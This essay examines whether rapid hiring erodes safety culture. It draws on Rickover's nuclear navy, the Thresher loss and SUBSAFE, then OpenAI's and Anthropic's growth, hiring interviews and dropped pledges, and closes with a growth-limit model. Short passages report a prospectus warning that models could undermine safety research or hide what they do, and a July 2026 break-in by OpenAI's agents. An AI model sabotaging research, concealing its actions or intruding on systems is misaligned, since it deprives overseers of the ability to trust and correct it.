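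Rickover personally interviewed every officer candidate. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, his deputy from 1960 to 1963 says three senior staff members first questioned each candidate separately and wrote down their opinions before comparing notes. They looked for intelligence, a capacity for hard work and the ability to think through an unfamiliar emergency. Rickover then tested whether the candidate would answer honestly under pressure.

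The interviews sometimes revealed problems that weren't in personnel files. One officer, proposed as second-in-command of the Enterprise, had only outstanding reports, but all three interviewers thought he was unsuitable. The deputy rang the commander who had written one of the reports. The commander admitted he had hardly observed the man and hadn't thought much of what he saw, but had felt unable to spoil a good record.

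That story comes from someone who helped run the system. According to the foreword to Duncan's book, the interviews were unfair and seldom touched on nuclear engineering, and the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he accepted. If so, his officers' quality may have owed more to the earlier screening and their training than to his judgement of character.

Naval reactor training was severe. Recruits spent six months studying reactor theory and six months operating a real reactor on land, and about one in ten failed. Those who passed had to qualify again on their own ship. To run a ship's engineering department, an officer needed two or three years at sea and had to pass further examinations at headquarters. Prospective captains took another three-month course there. New arrivals on a submarine had therefore already handled a reactor under supervision.

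Rickover also had unusual power to enforce his standards. He held posts in both the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactors, and had strong allies in Congress. In 1953, when the navy was about to retire him, Congress forced it to promote him instead. His representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him, and he forbade them to socialise with contractors. In October 1961 a review at the Portsmouth Naval Shipyard found that the yard's laboratory had accepted X-rays too poor to show whether reactor welds were sound. Rickover stopped all reactor work there.

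The staff behind these decisions tended to stay. When Rickover left, the 100 most senior people in his organisation had been there for an average of 15 years. The submarines could take in a steady flow of young officers partly because headquarters had lower turnover.

### The loss of USS Thresher

USS Thresher was the first of a new class of submarine that could dive much deeper than earlier ones. On 10 April 1963 it sank in a test dive more than 200 miles off Cape Cod. All 129 people on board died, including 17 civilians, according to NAVSEA (2025), the command responsible for the navy's ships.

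The submarine had just spent nine months in the Portsmouth yard, and many of its officers were new. In January the navy, desperately short of nuclear-trained officers, had moved the captain and second-in-command to other posts. The new captain, John Harvey, was an experienced nuclear submariner in his first command. Only five of his 11 officers were qualified in submarines, and only three had been aboard for long. Harvey persuaded the navy to postpone further transfers until after the trials. In a flooding drill about ten days before the loss, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak.

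Rickover's standards partly caused the shortage. The chief of naval personnel told the court of inquiry that the navy was producing missile submarines faster than it could find crews for them, and that Rickover accepted few of the experienced officers it sent him. Rickover replied that the navy had to adapt to the technology. Lower standards might have put unsuitable people in charge of reactors, but keeping standards high while the fleet grew so fast meant moving scarce officers from ship to ship. The navy could have avoided this choice only by building submarines more slowly or expanding training earlier.

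Even so, the newcomers probably didn't cause the disaster. The court thought the most likely sequence began with a leak from a pipe joint in the engine room. Spray then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost the power it needed to drive to the surface. Harvey tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air valves. In tests on a sister ship, ice blocked the same kind of valve within about 30 seconds.

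Duncan doubts part of this account, because Thresher reported only "minor difficulties" two or three minutes after the reactor had supposedly stopped. Rickover also thought the evidence of a reactor shutdown was weak, though he had an obvious stake in the question. Nobody has established the exact cause. A more practised crew might have reacted sooner, but Harvey's officers had not designed the valves or made the joints.

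Workers had made many of Thresher's pipe joints by silver-brazing, a process that joins two pipes with a melted alloy and is hard to inspect afterwards. Brazed joints had already caused trouble on other submarines, and Rickover had begun replacing them with welded ones in the systems he controlled, but the navy kept using brazing elsewhere on the ship. When the Portsmouth yard tested 145 of Thresher's older joints with ultrasound, 13.8% fell below the standard. The yard then stopped testing old joints without telling the office in Washington that had ordered the tests. The U.S. Navy notes that the method was still experimental and that a joint that failed the ultrasound test did not have to be redone if it passed the usual checks.

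The court traced the disaster to the rapid pace of technical change. In 1957 Rickover's engineers had worried that several submarines of the new class would be under construction before the first had been proven at sea. In 1959 a former nuclear submarine commander suggested that the navy build more of the previous class while it learned from Thresher. The navy was also asking fewer people to supervise more work. The head of the Bureau of Ships testified that his shipbuilding budget had nearly doubled in recent years while he was under orders to cut civilian staff and specialist engineering officers by 20%.

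### SUBSAFE

In June 1963 the navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify that each submarine could dive safely to its full test depth. Until a submarine passed, it had to stay in shallower water. Shipyards had to weld and X-ray critical pipes, or test brazed ones with ultrasound. They had to keep records proving they had checked every vital part. They also fitted valves the crew could close remotely and a simpler emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks.

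The navy originally intended to end the programme once its submarines met the new standards, but kept it going because ageing submarines developed new problems. Each certificate now expires after a set period. According to navy testimony published by SpaceRef, the criteria changed 37 times in the first 11 years, before the navy collected them in a manual in 1974. This kind of certification makes turnover less dangerous, because a new captain doesn't have to rely on someone in the yard remembering which joints were doubtful.

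According to the same testimony, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 20 more in the 60 years after 1963. NAVSEA says the navy has lost only one since SUBSAFE began, the Scorpion, which sank for unknown reasons in 1968 and had no SUBSAFE certificate.

The comparison favours SUBSAFE because the earlier period includes two world wars and much cruder boats, so losses might have fallen anyway. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, also warns that the total depends on whether one counts cases such as submarines that sank in a shipyard or later returned to service. But even if the true rate had already dropped to one loss every 15 years by 1963, the chance of losing no more than one submarine over the next 60 years would have been only about 9%. SUBSAFE, together with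 the better training and designs of the same period, probably made submarines safer.

### What would work in a frontier lab

An aircraft carrier's crew stays about the same size, so a newcomer fills a post that somebody has just left. The post already has a name and a place in the routine, and the people working alongside the newcomer know what its holder should be doing. In a company that doubles in size, half the posts may be new, and the people in them have to work out what the job is while they learn to do it.

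Newcomers on a carrier also have more established colleagues to learn from than newcomers in a fast-growing company. If 30% of the crew are new, there are more than two established people for every newcomer. In a company that triples in a year while a tenth of its original staff leave, there are more than two newcomers for every established person. Enthusiasm for on-the-job training can't make up for that difference.

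The navy can also send a chief petty officer wherever it needs one and hold sailors to a fixed term of service. A lab can require training, as the navy can, but its experienced staff can resign to join a rival. The lab can offer them money to stay, but those already rich from their shares may not need it.

The dangers on a flight deck are well understood, often because they have killed people before. Rochlin and colleagues described the navy's written guidelines as a "book of historical errors". A lab has a much shorter record of errors, and each new model may fail in ways that aren't in it. Carriers faced unfamiliar dangers too, when they had to absorb jets, angled decks and radar within a few years of the Second World War, and crews learned to use them at sea. But the navy could expect an accident to destroy an aircraft or, at worst, a ship. The labs say their worst accidents could be far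 larger, so they can't rely on learning from accidents.

These differences affect some of the navy's methods much more than others.

| Navy method | What it depends on | How well it would suit a fast-growing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can stop the work | Managers who don't punish false alarms | Well |
| Several people check each setting | Agreement on the right setting | Well for computer access, badly for judging a new model's behaviour |
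| A workup before full operation | Time, and equipment that stays much the same | Fairly well, if the lab repeats it for every major change |
| Qualification before responsibility | Enough teachers and a clearly defined job | Well for routine operations, less well for research |
| Long-serving specialists in every unit | Experienced people who stay | Badly when most staff are new |
| SUBSAFE-style certification | Knowledge of how the system can fail | Well for known faults only |
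| Independent technical authority | Protection from the people responsible for the schedule | Well, if the protection is real |

Giving everyone the right to stop the work is the easiest of these practices to copy, but it only helps if people use it. In February 2001 the nuclear submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship off Hawaii and sank it, killing nine people. The newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), reported that the sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain's actions, although their jobs required them to. It described a reliable culture that had become unreliable within hours. The operator and technician were trained members of an elite force. A recruit three weeks into a job at a lab, surrounded by famous researchers, may find it even harder to object.

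Qualification would limit how fast a lab could grow. Suppose it has 40 people who can teach others to run its most dangerous systems, and each can train two newcomers at a time over six months. It can qualify at most 160 people a year, however many it hires. New hires still waiting to qualify could do other work. Rickover's programme had a similar bottleneck, because its training reactors never had quite enough places, but the navy kept building submarines.

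Independent authority may transfer best to a fast-growing organisation, because it doesn't depend on stable roles or familiar hazards. Rickover used it while his programme was growing and its technology was new. But his independence came from outside the navy, through Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission. A head of safety whom the chief executive appoints, pays and can dismiss may have the same formal right to stop a launch, but would need much more courage to use it.

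## OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023

Outsiders know much less about daily work at OpenAI and Anthropic than Rochlin and colleagues learned about aircraft carriers by observing them at sea. Most of the public evidence comes from former employees, the companies and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. A former employee can be frank but saw only one part of the company for a year or two. Company statements cover the whole organisation, but the people who write them have a business to promote. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous source is well placed or just unhappy.

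### OpenAI as it tripled

The fullest first-hand account is French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI*, published in July 2025, three weeks after he left. He had founded a company before joining OpenAI, and he spent much of his last three months there launching Codex, a coding agent. He left without a quarrel and wrote that he might go back, so he had some reason to avoid harsh criticism.

He said "everything breaks when you scale that quickly", including internal communication, reporting lines, hiring and the process for releasing products. Nearly every leader had a very different job from two or three years before, and he thought this alone explained about 70% of leaders' departures. If he is right, famous resignations are weaker evidence about a company's principles than outsiders tend to assume.

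Teams duplicated a lot of work. French-Owen started on an internal project that resembled a ChatGPT feature another group was building. The company had three or four Codex prototypes before it decided to launch one, and he saw about half a dozen software libraries for tasks such as managing queues. People could start a project without asking permission, and the team planning to do the work usually made the decisions about it.

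Some of this duplication is sensible. Nobody knows in advance which research idea will succeed, so four small groups that each try a version of Codex may waste less effort than a committee that picks the wrong one. The six libraries are harder to defend, because engineers have to maintain all of them and anyone who changes teams may have to learn a new one. Letting people start work freely reduced the amount of coordination OpenAI needed but left it with more code to maintain.

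OpenAI's code also had problems. The company kept it in one huge repository with no enforced style, which held both careful libraries by Google veterans and throwaway experiments by new PhDs. The automatic tests on the main copy broke more often than one might expect, and a run could take half an hour. French-Owen attributed such problems to the engineering team growing quickly without enough tools, and said colleagues were working hard to fix them.

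Tests that keep failing can become a safety problem even if every failure is harmless, because engineers may get used to ignoring them, much as NASA got used to damaged O-rings. French-Owen doesn't say that anyone at OpenAI got used to ignoring failing tests, but he concluded that as more developers share the same code, it needs more guardrails that make it "hard to misuse". Boeing's redesigned door plug follows the same principle, that a newcomer who doesn't know the rule should still find it difficult to make the mistake.

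OpenAI had much less trouble with structural inertia than the theory would predict for a company of 3,000 people. French-Owen was struck by how quickly it made decisions and changed direction. When the Codex group asked for help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two arrived the next day. About 17 people built the product in seven weeks. Senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack.

That speed depended on experience. French-Owen described the Codex group as senior people who needed little direction, and thought the project would have failed without them. Most nights they worked until 11 or midnight, and five of them stayed up until 4 a.m. before the launch. He doesn't report that they skipped any safety checks. But they were rushing when two thirds of their colleagues at OpenAI were new and presumably needed their help, whereas the IAEA looks for enough experienced staff to do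 the work without haste.

He wrote that safety at OpenAI was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading its critics, and that many people were developing safety systems. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, where hidden text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Some people worked on more theoretical dangers, such as AI systems that seek power, but these weren't the focus. He thought OpenAI should publish much more of its safety work.

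French-Owen worked on a product, so he was well placed to see work on product safety and less likely to come across research on systems that didn't exist yet. OpenAI also restricted who could read what, with several Slack workspaces. And knowing that many people work on safety doesn't tell us what happens when one of them wants to delay a launch.

### Leike's resignation and what followed

Jan Leike, who jointly led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people, resigned in May 2024, the month French-Owen joined. He wrote on the social network X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, including safety, for some time. He then moved to Anthropic.

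The two accounts are compatible. Leike was concerned about long-term work, which French-Owen later found was not the focus. A company can employ many people to stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice while leaving another team short of computing power. Leike also left when OpenAI had little more than 1,000 people, before the year in which it tripled in size, and he blamed priorities, which leaders set. His statement is therefore poor evidence that newcomers had weakened the culture.

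After Leike left, OpenAI dissolved his team and spread its work among other groups. In September 2024 the company announced that a board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would oversee safety and could delay a launch. The committee's formal powers resemble the independent technical authority that Rickover had. Their value depends on whether the committee would stop a launch that the company badly wanted.

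In February 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of personnel, whose job covers hiring, onboarding and staff development. The company's announcement, *Arvind KC appointed Chief People Officer* (2026), promised growth while "preserving the culture and operating principles that have helped us get here", but didn't mention safety. The culture that French-Owen admired consisted largely of speed and freedom to act without permission, and preserving it would not necessarily make the company more careful.

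METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It studied how the agents behaved, so its inquiry is not evidence that hiring or staffing was to blame.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic relies heavily on choosing the right people. Mills (2026), whose article in *Scoop* draws on anonymous applicants and former employees, reports that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script.

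Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they dealt with it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has said the company has held culture interviews since its first day, but two former employees told Mills that the company added the stock question later. Posts on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously, suggest interviewers were asking it by 2025.

*Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), an admiring commentary by the Chinese business site Huxiu, says Anthropic's interviews assess whether candidates put the safety mission first, are kind and modest, and can handle complicated problems. Huxiu also reports that Anthropic talks unsuitable candidates out of joining, and that it refused to pay staff more to stay when Meta tried to poach them. By Huxiu's account, Anthropic lost only two people, both former Meta employees, while OpenAI lost dozens. This is some evidence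 that Anthropic attracts people who want more than money, but Huxiu is a second-hand source, and Anthropic's shares were rising fast enough to give staff another reason to stay.

The stock question covers a situation in which staff would be strongly tempted to resist a safety decision, but candidates can now prepare for it. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and the right answer is easy to guess. One person wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. If interviewers mark people down for such answers, they may be favouring good liars over honest candidates with ordinary feelings about money.

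Even a fairly good interview can't make up for a worse pool of applicants. Suppose 90% of applicants who would put the mission first pass the interview. The table shows the share of mission-first people among those who pass, depending on the pass rate for everyone else.

| Mission-first applicants | Mission-first recruits if half of the others pass | Mission-first recruits if coaching lets 80% of the others pass |
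|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 82% |
| 60% | 73% | 63% |
| 30% | 44% | 33% |

With these invented figures, a fall in the share of mission-first applicants from 80% to 30% does far more harm than coaching. When a company's shares are about to make its staff rich, its mix of applicants will probably change.

Anthropic must also find enough interviewers. It added about 70 people a week in the ten months to September 2026. If one culture interview in four led to a hire, it needed at least 280 interviews a week, which would take 140 interviewers doing two each. Half the staff had been there less than about nine months, so recent recruits will be deciding who fits a culture they are still learning, unless Anthropic reserves these interviews for long-serving staff.

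Anthropic has made some choices that resemble the one in the interview. In 2026 it lost government contracts after refusing to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, because of safety concerns. But its staff have not yet faced a safety decision that makes them all poorer. As Mills pointed out, it isn't clear that these decisions cost Anthropic money overall. Its Claude app reached the top of the US download charts after the dispute with the military.

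### The chief executive's time

Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on making sure Anthropic's culture is good. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he talks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document that can cover anything from product strategy to geopolitics. He also answers employees' questions and posts his thoughts on Slack. He says he tells staff the truth about problems and avoids the defensive language that a company often needs in public.

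Someone who attends every talk hears Amodei speak for roughly 26 hours a year, which is plenty of time to learn what he worries about. But to learn how to judge whether a strange test result is serious, they need a colleague who has done it before.

The claim is the chief executive's own estimate, made when Anthropic had about 2,500 people. Stories about it were still appearing in October, as the company prepared to sell shares, but Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* quotes the same February interview. It is not known whether Amodei kept up that share of his time while the staff doubled.

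Huxiu notes that Amodei insisted on giving all seven of Anthropic's founders equal shares, and argues that each can pass on the company's values in a different part of it. This is plausible, but each founder now has far more people to reach. Anthropic has grown from an office of 40 people, or roughly six per founder, to 5,300 employees, or 757 per founder.

Amodei's brief slowdown in hiring in 2024 also reflected the kind of people he wanted. Contrary Research quotes him as saying that Anthropic had concentrated on senior recruits from leading companies and on theoretical physicists "who learn fast". Such people should become useful quickly and need less of their colleagues' time. He doesn't mention safety in the quoted remarks.

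### Share wealth and motives

In the same podcast, Amodei said everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". Six months later, a source told Mills that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Fore (2026) also described concern among the company's leaders about the fortune their staff were about to make. The account of Amodei's doubt is second-hand, but notable because a chief executive about to sell shares has good reason to praise his staff.

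But people at Anthropic had mixed motives early on. Ivan Vendrov joined in a junior role in late 2022, when about 40 people worked in the office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that at lunch one day somebody said they were all there because they feared AI might destroy humanity. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject. Vendrov was writing four years later, and he warns that he relied on memory and changed some personal details.

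The attitude to money was stricter then. A recruiter asked Vendrov to pledge two thirds of his shares to charity, as the founders had, and he couldn't quite tell whether the job depended on it. After the company brought in a sushi chef as a surprise, a founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Not all the early staff were devoted to safety, so later recruits could hardly have diluted a consensus on it, but they may have diluted the feeling that getting rich was slightly embarrassing.

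EconoTimes put Anthropic employees' equity at $232.5 billion at the flotation price, or about $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. Early staff hold much more than recent ones, though, and former staff may own part of the total. The average also changes with the share price. Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading towards $1 trillion by late November.

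Wealth on this scale gives employees a financial reason to avoid delays. Someone with $5 million of shares would lose $1 million by reporting a fault that postponed a model and cut the share price by a fifth. Most people would still report an obvious danger. The incentive is more likely to matter in doubtful cases, where an engineer has to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work.

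Money can also make people braver, because an engineer with $10 million can object to a launch without worrying about losing their salary, and can resign if nobody listens. But engineers that rich are mostly early staff, and each one who resigns takes away some of the experience that newcomers need.

### AI agents and attention

Anthropic's headcount now understates how much of its work is not done by experienced employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company itself, compared the hours employees worked with the hours worked by the AI agents they directed. By August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was also writing more code, processing more contracts and closing more sales per employee than before.

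Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many instead built tools to monitor the agents, which is sensible but means relying on a summary. Experienced staff therefore have to divide their attention between teaching new colleagues and checking agents' work.

Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring, and that hiring managers cared more about autonomy and judgement and less about technical knowledge. Experienced recruits probably make fewer beginner's mistakes, but a company that asks people to use their own judgement needs them to agree on what is dangerous.

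Anthropic acknowledges part of this risk in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research". If the models misbehave, they could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company added that it may get worse at measuring whether its models are safe, because some have learned to hide what they are doing. Slower hiring would raise the number of experienced people available to check each newcomer's work, but it would do nothing about misbehaviour that a model hides.

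### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling more capable models. The company attributed the change to competition and a lack of regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

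Anthropic's leaders made this decision, and several of them had founded the company because they thought OpenAI was too careless. So although it happened during rapid hiring, it wasn't a case of norm dilution. If they had kept the company at 300 people who all remembered the original promise, they would have faced the same rivals and the same lack of regulation.

Growth may still have contributed by making a pause more expensive. A company with thousands of employees and nearly 2,000 large customers has far more to lose by stopping than a research group does, and the cost keeps rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion by October. This pressure is closer to structural inertia than to dilution, because even a staff made up entirely of founders would have found those commitments hard to ignore.

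Anthropic's explanation is evidence of drift under Barkett and colleagues' test, because the rule loosened under pressure from rivals. But unlike the shuttle's managers, Anthropic's leaders announced the change to the standard and gave a reason.

Some critics think the drift began earlier. An automatic summary of a critical post on an effective altruism forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, lists commitments that Anthropic allegedly weakened without openly admitting it. They included planning for pauses and defining the next level of precautions before training models that needed the current one. If the post is right, the 2026 decision was the latest of several small steps, which looks more like the Challenger story. However, this evidence is a second-hand account of one critic's argument, and leaders wrote every version of the policy.

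On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a public statement. It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed" (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

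A spokesperson for Anthropic told Nolan that the company remained true to its aim of creating "a race to the top on safety", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and other companies compete to be as careful. The strategy works only if rivals follow. When Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pledge, it admitted that its rivals had influenced it more on this point than it had influenced them.

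This dispute is about strategy, and a company staffed entirely by veterans could have had it. The most direct evidence of dilution comes from three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Five anonymous people can't speak for more than 5,000, and those who left early are comparing the company with a much smaller one. Still, their account is consistent with what one would expect from the arithmetic on newcomers.

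The head of Anthropic's safeguards research resigned in early 2026. *Mission as Management*, a blog post on the company's culture, quotes the resignation letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The researcher wrote that they had seen this repeatedly throughout their time at Anthropic, so the latest intake can't be the only cause.

### Can staff hold their leaders to a norm?

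If leaders abandon a norm, the remaining safeguard inside the company is staff who object. Researchers at the frontier labs have unusual power to do this because the best of them are so scarce that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI investor says that chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

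There are some signs that pressure from employees works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation, and it later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

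OpenAI gave a different explanation for its change of policy. A spokesperson told Curi that the company welcomed internal debate but that its positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Other people close to the companies said executives were also responding to public hostility and to safety incidents. The researchers probably had some influence, but other pressures were pushing in the same direction.

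In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent the previous three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Two senior colleagues supported him publicly and kept their jobs, at least at first. One, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this decade above 10%. The other, Samuel Marks, said the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed but kept building it because of competition (Gilman, 2026, *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*).

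Senior staff at Anthropic can say in public that their employer's work might kill everyone. This is a strength, and many companies would have dismissed them. Coxon had come from a rival within the previous three years, which suggests that a fairly recent arrival may hold a norm more firmly than the people who taught it. But speaking freely hasn't slowed the work. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

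The successes that Curi describes concerned donations, legislation and government contracts. A company loses much less by giving way on these than by delaying its next model. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" that keeping its systems safe requires. Even if the allegation is accurate, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious about what they say.

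Only a few famous researchers have this kind of influence. A new safety engineer has no rival company offering a fortune and hasn't yet learned which manager will listen. When a company grows fast, the number of people who could notice a problem therefore rises faster than the number who could make leaders act on it.

Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote through a separate class of shares, but only on certain limited questions, according to the company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus also describes a trust of financially disinterested outsiders that can choose a majority of the board, and a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

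Mowshowitz reads the arrangement as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If the founders can't do so alone, the employees could protect the trust by refusing to join them. But the arrangement doesn't let employees overrule the founders, and more than half of the employees joined in 2026. Employees might also have to vote on a costly safety decision while much of their own wealth is in the company's shares.

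## Can fast hiring and a safety culture coexist?

The history of OpenAI and Anthropic can't show whether fast hiring destroys a safety culture, because both companies' leaders were changing the rules while the newcomers arrived. The argument that it must is that people learn part of how to be careful from experienced colleagues, because some of it is unwritten, such as a sense of which odd test results deserve another day's work. Each of those colleagues can teach only a limited number of people at once. When a large enough share of the staff has never learned the practice, the argument goes, it dies out because too few people remain to insist on it.

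If all four of these premises are true, no company can grow faster than a certain rate and stay careful, however sincere its leaders are. The argument doesn't limit size, so a company could still reach 50,000 people if it grew slowly enough.

### Penrose's limit on growth

The idea that experienced staff limit growth comes from the economist Edith Penrose, whose 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* was mainly about how fast firms can grow, rather than how big they get. Mahoney (2009) summarises her reasoning in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*. Able people become a management team by learning to work together. A firm can't buy that experience, so it has to turn recruits into managers. This takes up the time of its existing managers, whom it needs "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". Once the recruits have learned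 the work, the existing managers have time again and the firm can plan its next expansion.

Penrose was writing about efficiency, not safety. She expected a firm that grew too fast to become less efficient, which is a milder claim than saying its practices would break down. She also wrote mainly about managers, but Kor and Mahoney (2004) include top technical talent in the bottleneck she described, which makes her argument more relevant to a frontier lab.

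### How fast is too fast?

Suppose a company starts the year with H people, all of whom know its practices. A fraction a of them leave, so (1 − a)H remain. If each of those can bring on m newcomers during the year, the company can end it with at most (1 − a)(1 + m)H people who know the practices. The largest growth factor that leaves nobody untaught is therefore

(1 − a)(1 + m).

If a tenth of the staff leave each year and each remaining experienced person can bring on one newcomer, headcount can grow to at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, times its starting size in a year.

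OpenAI had 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach 8,000 by December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026). That growth factor of 1.78 is just within the limit only because it covers about nine months. At the same pace, the factor over a full year would be about 2.1.

| Pace of growth | Growth factor over a year | Newcomers each experienced person must bring on (if 10% leave) | Untaught share of staff if each brings on only one |
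|---|---|---|---|
| The limit when m is 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0% |
| OpenAI's 2026 plan | 2.1 | 1.3 | 14% |
| Anthropic, ten months to September 2026 | 2.7 | 2 | 33% |
| Tripling in a year | 3 | 2.3 | 40% |

The conclusion about every company in the table depends on m, and the value of 1 is only an assumption. If m is 2.5, a company can triple in a year and still teach everyone, but if m is 0.5, it can grow by only 35%. Keeping people longer makes less difference. With m at 1, the limit rises only from 1.8 to 2 if nobody leaves.

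The formula is also generous, because it lets last year's recruits teach this year's. Suppose they need a further year of ordinary work first. Next year's staff will then consist of everyone who stays, plus m newcomers for each person who was already there a year ago and hasn't left. If the company grows steadily by a factor g, this means that

g² = (1 − a)g + m(1 − a)².

With m at 1 and a at 0.1, the limit falls from 1.8 to 1.46.

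### Measuring how many people one person can teach

Air traffic control gives some idea of how many newcomers experienced staff can train each year in a dangerous job. The FAA, Boeing's regulator, also employs most American controllers. In the 2025 financial year it hired 2,028 trainees, the most since 2008, and it ended the year with about 10,700 fully certified controllers. That is about one new trainee for every five certified controllers. The FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* calls training capacity "the primary constraint on workforce growth", so the agency presumably couldn't have taken on many more.

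An m of 0.2 would limit growth to about 8% a year with the same leaving rate, and the FAA's total workforce grew by 4%. One reason is that many trainees fail. AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees* puts the failure rate at the FAA's academy above 30% in 2024. The FAA example shows that m can be far below 1, but a lab shouldn't simply borrow the figure of 0.2, because controllers take two to three years to train and part of the bottleneck is the academy's supply of classrooms and instructors.

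A lab could find its own m with an experiment. The lab would randomly assign one, two or three recruits to each experienced colleague, then give all the recruits the same test after six months. They might review ten changes to a model's safeguards, some with planted faults, and decide which of several strange results need investigating. The lab would also track the experienced colleagues' work, because someone might teach three recruits well but stop checking code. The highest ratio at which both groups still do well is the number one person can teach at a time. If training takes six months, m is twice that number.

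The FAA already measures some of this. Its *Controller Workforce Plan* for 2023 to 2032 compares the time trainees take to qualify with goals of one and a half to three years, depending on the facility. The agency also tries to keep trainees below 35% of all controllers. A lab that adopted this ceiling and took a year to train people could grow by at most 38% a year if a tenth of its staff left each year.

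The ceiling is a planning rule, not a known breaking point. The share of trainees reached 52% in the years after the 1981 controllers' strike. The ceiling is still a useful check on headcount, which can overstate how many people are ready to work alone. According to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan*, the workforce grew by 411 in the 2024 financial year, but the number of certified controllers, including those retraining for a new post, rose by only 108.

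### Does the limit show up in practice?

If Penrose was right, a company that grows fast in one period should slow down in the next, because its experienced managers can't cope with the extra demands. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* sets out this prediction. In *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries*, Tan and Mahoney (2007) judged earlier tests of it "supportive, but not robust".

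Tan and Mahoney examined 118 investments by Japanese manufacturers in American industries. They compared the growth in each one's staff between its first and fourth years with its growth over the next three. Across the whole sample, those that grew fast at first did not slow down later, but those with few expatriates from the Japanese parent company did, while those with many kept growing. This supports the idea that a shortage of experienced colleagues limits growth, although the effect of expatriates was only borderline significant after allowing for other influences. On average, about one employee in ten was an expatriate, so a few experienced people may be enough to teach many others in a factory.

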